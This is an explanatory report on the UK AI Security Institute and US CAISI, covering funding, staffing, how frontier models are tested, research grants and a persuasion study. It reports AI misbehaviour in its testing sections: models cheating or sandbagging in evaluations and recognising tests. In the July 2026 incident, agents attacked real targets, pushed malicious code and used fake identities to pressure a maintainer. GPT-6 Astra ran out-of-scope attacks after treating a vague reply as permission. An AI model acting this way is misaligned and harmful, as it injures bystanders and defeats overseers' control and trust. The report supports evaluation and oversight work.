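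Jay Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law would provide $20 million a year. At a hearing of the House science committee in July, Obernolte said the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. He had proposed an amendment for that amount in June, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Even if the bill passes, Congress will normally have to approve the money separately each year.

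Yearly budgets make it hard to plan. US CAISI can't be sure of its budget beyond the next spending deal. UK AISI knows roughly what its budget will be until 2030, though ministers could change it, so it can offer researchers jobs lasting several years or commit to long projects.

### What the comparison leaves out

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million into $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, roughly nine times US CAISI's budget, and the current £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times. In July, Transformer gave a lower estimate of almost six times but didn't show its calculation.

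Whichever ratio is right, it is a weaker measure of testing capacity than it seems. UK AISI has perhaps three times as many staff as US CAISI, so most of the extra money must pay for something other than staff. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. If all 100 employees earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of this year's budget. Pensions and other employment costs would add to this but still leave a lot for computing, contractors and grants.

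Grants count towards an institute's spending, but the researchers they fund work elsewhere and would not appear in its headcount. In March 2025 UK AISI opened a £5 million fund that offered up to £200,000 per project, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund could support 25 projects at the maximum amount.

Institutes also use staff paid by other agencies. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team that would work jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. US CAISI brings in specialists from other agencies for some of its tests. If an expert from a government weapons laboratory spends a month helping to test a model, the cost may stay in the laboratory's budget.

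Computing time can be just as hard to trace. The plan that provided UK AISI's £240 million also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, Britain's shared computing facilities for AI research. The expansion is a separate item, so the institute's budget doesn't show the value of any time it gets on those machines.

Companies can also contribute a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than three years of UK AISI's planned budget. None of this goes to UK AISI. The companies set the prices of their models, so providing the credits may cost them much less than £200 million. A public body that relied on such gifts for its testing would have another reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.

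The staff ratio of about three to one is probably a better guide than the budget ratio to how much testing the two institutes can do relative to each other. It's still imperfect, because both institutes borrow people and neither publishes a full count of them.

### What a larger US CAISI would buy

Several American think tanks want to make the centre much bigger. In a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, the Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person including computing and other costs. It wants the centre to write guidelines on managing very rapid improvements in AI and to advise senior officials and developers directly.

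The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, has proposed $50–100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the July hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A larger centre seems to face little opposition in principle, but Congress hasn't paid for one so far.

The Federation of American Scientists published the most detailed plan, written when the centre's budget was also $10 million. It proposed an enlarged body called CAISI+, with 80–150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million in setup costs. CAISI+ would test models for catastrophic risks, research ways to make them more reliable, and give the president and the National Security Council emergency assessments.

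A highly secure computing facility is central to the plan. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Testers who have the weights can examine the model's inner workings or alter it, while those who use the developer's website or programming interface can mostly only send it questions and read the answers. But a body that holds the weights must keep spies from stealing them, because a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

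The federation therefore wants a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The memo cites an estimate that it would need 128–512 advanced processors, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Building something that secure takes time, and the federation expected the whole programme to take at least 18 months. It suggested that the centre use the Energy Department's classified computers until then, and keep using the department's machines for less sensitive tests afterwards.

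Congress could therefore fund the proposal's two parts separately. It could pay for more staff first and have them use existing secure computers, then decide on a new facility once it was clear how often developers would share their weights. But developers have good reason to fear theft, so they might agree to share their weights only after the facility exists.

More money wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the centre's results. Transformer argued that the centre lacks authority and influence as well as funds. The Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists both seem to have anticipated this, since each proposes more direct access to senior officials along with a bigger budget.

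### Pay and hiring rules

Governments can't come close to matching what AI companies pay. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work for at most £145,000 (about $195,000). Paying 100 people £1 million each would cost the institute £100 million a year, and some of them could still earn more at a company.

It relies instead on people who want to do the work for other reasons. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Some of his colleagues call their time there a "tour of duty", and Kratsios used the same phrase for the recruitment he wanted at US CAISI. Short stays bring in people with recent experience of how companies build models, but an institute then keeps losing the people it has trained, perhaps to companies whose models they have tested.

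Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits even more than the lower salary. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Many of the best-qualified candidates have valuable shares in AI companies, and few of them would sell those shares to work at an institute.

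Some American hiring rules would be easier to change. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "direct hire" authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual competition for federal jobs, and posts in the "excepted service", which fall outside the standard civil service hiring process. It also suggests retention bonuses and the government's higher pay scales for senior scientists. These changes would help US CAISI hire faster and narrow the pay gap a little, but they wouldn't have kept Collin Burns in his job as director.

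## How does an institute test a frontier model?

In April 2026, UK AISI reported on whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company computer network without human help. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

### Getting access and choosing the risk

Anthropic voluntarily gave UK AISI access to a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved at one stage of its development. British law does not require this access. In its hacking tests, UK AISI has normally switched off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with cyberattacks, to find out the most a model can do.

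UK AISI doesn't test every new model. In 2024 it said it focused on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability. UK AISI says its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The report covered subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology.

Hacking is one of the easier dangers to test directly. Testers can build a network with known weaknesses, let a model attack it, and have a program check whether the model got in, but they can't do anything similar with a biological weapon.

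### Building the tasks

UK AISI's simpler hacking tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges. The testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system with a security weakness, and the model has to find the weakness and use it to retrieve the flag. The challenges have four difficulty levels. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time.

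Each challenge tests only a few skills, but a real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines. The institute therefore built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The range that Mythos completed, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves the kind of computers that control industrial equipment.

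Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

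### Running the model

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software that runs its commands on an isolated computer. The model receives the result of each command and then writes the next one. This cycle can repeat for many hours. If the record of commands and results gets too long for the model to process at once, the model replaces the earlier part with a summary.

The testers also have to decide how long the model may keep trying. They measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit.

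Testing a capable model with a small token budget can make it look weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including UK AISI's hacking tests. On the five sets outside hacking, the models could use ten to a thousand times more tokens than usual and submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in several subjects, including hacking and advanced mathematics, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets.

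The researchers recommended that testers report how scores change with the budget instead of giving a single number. Scores at large budgets show what a rich attacker could achieve, and scores at small budgets show what almost anyone could.

Feedback also affects the results. In the hacking tests, the software reported whether the model had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress. This is fairly realistic, because an attacker can usually tell whether they have got in. But someone asking a model for help with chemistry may not find out that the answer was wrong until much later, if at all.

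### What ten attempts can establish

A program scores each attempt at The Last Ones by counting how many of the 32 steps the model completed. The first version of Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

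Ten attempts are a small sample, so a model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate well above or below 30%. The last column below gives a 95% interval for each model (calculated with Wilson's method), roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result.

| Model | Results published | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
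| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap, and the results don't prove that the newer one was better at this task. If both versions had the same chance of success, and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by luck. But it also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and the first version had failed to finish it, so the newer version probably was better.

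The zeros are also uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative here, because it shows that Opus 4.6 usually got about halfway.

Ten attempts can still show that a model is able to do something, since one success is enough. They also give a rough idea of how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

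### Comparing the model with human experts

The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. UK AISI has better data on human completion times for its narrow suite, a large collection of shorter hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take.

The institute uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

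In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing a little less than threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar rate.

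Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but the institute couldn't measure by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth after the testers removed the token limit.

A model with a horizon of several hours also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time. Models struggle with some tasks that people can do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

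### Telling the company, the government and the public

The institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security agencies and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also shares the results of its hacking tests with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice for businesses. UK AISI's report on Mythos urged organisations to install security updates promptly, limit who can access their systems and keep detailed logs.

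The public sees only part of this work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found that the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two models and had given results for 22 others without naming them. The institute has since published results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and several other named models. But no law requires it to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished results are more worrying.

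People can also disagree about what a published result means. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* noted that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what the models can do, since attackers may need time to learn to use them and developers' safeguards may have stopped some attacks.

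### Testing chemistry, biology and safeguards

Testers measure skills related to making chemical or biological weapons, such as answering expert questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. They can't ask a model to help make a weapon and then see whether it works.

UK AISI gave its questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. UK AISI reports that by the end of 2025 the best models had far surpassed the experts in biology and were catching up quickly in chemistry.

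A model's high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could use its answers in a laboratory, where success also depends on equipment, materials and practical skill. Uplift studies can test this more directly, but they are slower and more expensive, and researchers have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

When UK AISI tests safeguards, it leaves them on and has its red team try to get past them. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers have sometimes given UK AISI and US CAISI deep access to their systems for this purpose. Testers who know how a filter works can find its weaknesses faster than an outsider could, so the time they take may understate how long an ordinary attacker would need.

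The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that safeguards were improving, but that testers could still bypass them in every system they had tried. Protection also varied between companies. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems, so safeguards that resist human testers may still fail against automated attacks.

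Open-weight models need a different kind of safeguard because anyone can download one and remove its filters. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked on protein models but that further training might undo it.

### How US CAISI's tests differ

US CAISI's early published tests, run jointly with the British institute in late 2024, covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then it has put much of its public effort into comparing Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that the models it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American models in performance and security.

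In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench measures a narrower skill than The Last Ones does, because the model doesn't have to find the flaw or move through a network.

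UK AISI has also compared Chinese and American models on its own tests. It found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, were about as good at hacking as American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to UK AISI, one of the two models was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on the cyber ranges, so a comparison based only on short tasks could understate the gap.

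US CAISI also builds tests with private companies. It developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with Scale AI, which published the set in the autumn of 2026. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, so refusing all of them would make a model less useful to ordinary chemists.

Scale tried the questions on about 30 models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best models reached 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered a question even when they identified possible harmful uses for it. They didn't refuse more often when they rated a question's risk as high and its benefit as low.

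Scale kept the questions private, because a model that has seen a test during training can score well without having the skill. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST took the same approach in July in a wider programme that grades models on data they can't have seen. Private questions make scores more trustworthy, but other researchers can't check whether the questions are any good.

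US CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations, so it's hard to compare the two institutes' methods fairly. CAISI may well run long attack simulations like the British ones without saying so.

### What the tests can miss

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that passing a test proves a model has an ability. Failing proves much less, because the testers may have supplied poor tools, set too small a budget or run out of time. For example, Mythos failed Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

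Outside testers often have little time before a model's release, and the developer may still be changing the model. UK AISI published results for the first version of Mythos before it received a better one. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, even if later versions have the same name.

Once models complete all the longest tasks, the tests also can no longer show which model is better or how fast the technology is improving. UK AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, but these take time to make and models may soon complete them as well.

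Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it tries to achieve its goal through an action that is forbidden or outside the task's scope. In July 2026 the institute said that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least occasionally in its hacking evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right, even though a single attempt can produce millions of tokens of text.

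A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and who one of its human operators was.

Testers particularly worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to seem less dangerous. Some models can do this when told to, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the end of 2025, the UK institute had not caught a model doing it intentionally in a real test. It warned that its detection methods might work less well on more capable models, so the lack of cases is only partly reassuring.

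### The July 2026 incident

In August UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations during one of its tests in late July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

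In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

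Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about 21%. This isn't a good estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single agent, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The institute was partly responsible. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, which made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going outside the intended scope. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking real systems. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff discovered the problem on 28 July only because general security software flagged unusual data leaving the system, and they stopped the runs within about an hour. But the faulty setup can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because an agent sometimes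 behaved the same way with correct instructions.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute was ready to resume most of them. It had introduced live monitoring, changed how it designed tests, and tightened control of internet access, which testers must now justify each time instead of allowing by default.

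On 16 October, US CAISI, the NSA and the US government's cybersecurity agency published similar advice. They recommended ten practices to developers and testers, including letting agents reach only approved addresses, checking that monitoring works before restarting an agent, and reporting incidents and near misses. The practices are voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

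UK AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken its targets for part of the simulation. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They then changed the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The attacks didn't become less frequent, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When researchers asked whether continuing would be harmful, the model often said yes, but it still attacked when they let it continue.

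Anthropic ran its own experiment, restarting models from one point in the record of the incident. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain it, but the newer models might also have recognised that they were in a test.

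Simulations prevent agents from harming real people but make this question harder to answer. In September UK AISI ran a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version of the internet, again with the model's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

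Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed parts of the local environment, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

UK AISI thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but said simulation awareness was the main limitation of its results. It designed the test using information from earlier incidents, and said that finding kinds of failure no model had yet shown was still an unsolved problem.

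## What other research have the institutes taken on, and how do they choose it?

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safer takes further research. In March 2025 UK AISI announced that it would carry out and fund more of this research. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that models were gaining abilities faster than anyone was developing protections against those abilities.

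Two months later the institute set out its plans in *Our Research Agenda*. The table below lists the six areas of risk it chose, with examples from the agenda and from UK AISI's later work.

| Risk area | UK AISI's concern | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and more sophisticated | Planned studies comparing novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet |
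| Dual-use science | Models that are good at science could also help people misuse it | Testing whether AI agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers |
| Criminal misuse | AI could help criminals more than the internet already does | A set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement |
| Autonomous systems | AI could cause catastrophic harm without human direction | 50 tasks testing skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet |
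| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI could disrupt jobs, markets and essential services | A study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, to find out what agents do |
| Human influence | AI could manipulate or deceive people | Experiments on persuasion |

UK AISI said it chooses research subjects by looking for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make much worse, and solutions that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver. It did not explain how it weighs these against each other.

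The published agenda is also incomplete. UK AISI left out the details of its work on dual-use science and said that some of its methods and aims were too sensitive to publish.

UK AISI also works on solutions. Its safeguards researchers look for better ways to prevent misuse, such as making a model forget one dangerous skill without losing useful ones. Another team works on overseeing models that developers can't fully trust. The institute expects this oversight to become unreliable as models improve, so it also supports alignment research, which aims to build AI that acts as people intend.

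### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear plant operators have written them for decades. UK AISI began sketching them for AI in August 2024, mostly for future models.

That November it published a template for an "inability" argument, which is an argument that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. A developer using the template would identify the attacks it was worried about, work out which skills they required, and show that the model failed tests of those skills even when testers tried hard to help it succeed.

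A mistake at any step can ruin the argument. The developer might overlook a kind of attack or give the model too few tokens to show what it can do.

An inability argument also stops working once a model has the ability. Claude Mythos Preview can take over a simulated company network, so its developer would have to argue that safeguards prevent attackers from using it that way. In May 2025, UK AISI published an example safety case based on safeguards.

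UK AISI also uses safety cases to choose research. Its researchers write down the argument they would like to be able to make about a future model, then treat each step that nobody can yet support as a research problem.

For example, the alignment team started with arguments that an AI system is honest, reasoning that people could use an honest system to help with other safety research without worrying that it was secretly sabotaging the work.

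One possible way to train such a system is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, the person may be able to judge answers to questions they couldn't have answered alone.

But a dishonest debater might be able to produce an argument so tangled that its honest opponent can't find the flaw in time. The time it takes to write the argument grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the time it takes to refute it can grow exponentially. Suppose that for a problem of size n, writing takes n² steps and refuting takes 2ⁿ. When n is 50, the dishonest debater needs 2,500 steps and the honest one needs more than a million billion.

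UK AISI made this one of the problems it wanted to solve. Irving is now its chief scientist, so the institute probably chooses problems based partly on what its senior researchers already know well.

### Alignment research and other grants

UK AISI pays outside researchers to work on alignment through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The project's funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

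UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants averaging about £450,000.

One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to follow. LawZero also trains the checking part to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals.

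Other grants went to people outside AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems, including whether developers can influence a system's behaviour by making it forget things. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or about a fifth, and the other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic organisations, and the Canadian and Australian institutes. UK AISI's account of the selection process doesn't mention any role for the companies in choosing projects. But the companies could affect the institute's priorities, because it can run larger programmes on subjects they are willing to help pay for.

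In February UK AISI planned to open a second round that summer. By August it had written on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expected to offer other academic grants.

| Programme | Opened | Subject | Total | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | Protecting society and essential services from the effects of AI | At most £4 million for the first 20 projects | Up to £200,000 |
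| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Misuse of AI, failures in critical systems, and human oversight | £5 million | £50,000–£200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Making AI act as people intend | £27 million, including partners' money | £50,000–£1 million |

The £4 million is a calculation from the number of projects and the maximum grant.

Systemic safety means preparing society for AI instead of changing the AI itself. A researcher might study how a hospital or court could cope when the models it relies on make mistakes. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the institute asked for research on problems likely to arise in the next two to five years. A British organisation had to lead each project, but up to 30% of the money could go abroad.

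UK AISI reserved the option of using a partial lottery to draw up the shortlist. A lottery can be reasonable because reviewers often can't reliably tell a good early-stage proposal from a slightly better one. The institute made the final decisions after advice from a panel of experts.

The Challenge Fund was open to universities and non-profits worldwide. According to UK AISI's *Grants* page, proposals should be for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This aim is sensible but hard to enforce, because every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant.

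### Effects on people

UK AISI also studies how AI affects the people who use it. It has asked more than a thousand people how chatbots should behave, and most British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it isn't human and avoid expressing emotions. In a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit, it measured how much AI helps people with common office tasks.

In June 2026 researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and two other universities published a study of whether AI could out-persuade skilled humans (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In four experiments, 6,923 people held a total of 18,978 text conversations.

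In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. For comparison, some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

Conversations with a persuasive AI moved people's ratings about 13 points further than unrelated chats did. The AI moved ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

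The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. They could use it to practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

AI seems to win largely because it can supply so much information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, and the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

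This is good evidence that speed and length matter, but the researchers changed both at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a professional canvasser or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

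Most of these effects didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed about two-thirds of the participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

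A single conversation is therefore unlikely to permanently change someone's politics. It could still matter just before an election, and nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, while a voter can ignore an unwanted message. The researchers prevented everyone from pasting in text, which may have put humans at a disadvantage if they could otherwise have used prepared answers.

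UK AISI doesn't allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts. Many contain personal data, and anyone with the transcripts and the results could use them to train a more persuasive AI.

### What other countries' institutes study

US CAISI, part of a standards agency, concentrates on measuring AI systems, making AI agents secure and writing voluntary guidelines. Its work on agents covers hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to try to make an agent that reads it obey them. UK AISI also works on hijacking and has invited the public to find such attacks through a bug bounty, which pays people who find them.

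The two institutes test for many of the same risks, but US CAISI has no published equivalent of Britain's large programmes on alignment or human influence. One explanation is its budget, since the whole Alignment Project costs more than three times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute names two main groups of risks: fake content used for impersonation and fraud, and systems that are dangerous or hard for people to oversee. Researchers funded through CIFAR propose their own projects.

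According to *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024), the CIFAR money supports work at Canada's three main AI research centres, Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute, and at other laboratories that apply. The National Research Council's projects include cybersecurity, and some are likely to be secret. This arrangement lets academics pursue ideas that officials might not think of and keeps sensitive work inside government.

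Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, who work at a Canadian think tank, wanted the institute to focus on catastrophic risks that countries can only address together. They also asked it to study political questions, such as who should decide whether a company may build a dangerous system. They thought Canada was unlikely to produce the next OpenAI and might do better to develop smaller AI systems that are safe by design.

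Japan's institute has mostly produced guides, including ones on evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Singapore's institute develops testing tools and studies ways to identify AI-generated content. This work suits small institutes without leading AI developers nearby, because guides and tools can be useful without early access to a frontier model.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare with the others because its technical work mainly has to support enforcement of the AI Act, which already determines many of its research choices.

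### How the institutes choose

Most of the evidence on how institutes choose their research comes from Britain. The considerations they use to choose would also apply to a new subject, such as compute verification.

The severity of the risk is the best-documented test, because UK AISI lists it in its agenda. It is hard to apply because it requires comparing a small chance of catastrophe with a larger chance of moderate harm, and UK AISI publishes no scores or rankings showing how it does this. The severity of the risk from persuasion, for example, depends on how many people will have persuasive conversations and how often, since one conversation has a small lasting effect.

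It's less clear whether the institutes look for subjects that companies neglect. UK AISI documents a version of this criterion for its grants, and DSIT promised to prioritize work that would not happen without the Challenge Fund. The criterion isn't applied to the institute's own research in its agenda, so any claim that the institute uses it there is an inference.

Alignment fits this inference only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic both study alignment themselves and help pay for the Alignment Project. They may still do too little of the slower, more theoretical work, and they have less reason than a public body to share results that help their rivals. That would be a good argument for public funding, but UK AISI's stated reason is that progress on safety as a whole is too slow.

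UK AISI says it looks for work best suited to a government-backed body. Some of its research clearly needs one. For example, officials helped write its questions about crime, and its work on weapons draws on secret knowledge. UK AISI says its tests of safeguards also relied on non-public details from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies could share these with a private group too, but they may trust a government more with sensitive information.

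The persuasion study needed much less from the state. It used online volunteers and commercially available models, so a well-funded university could probably have done it alone. UK AISI's advantages there were its money and its independence from AI companies.

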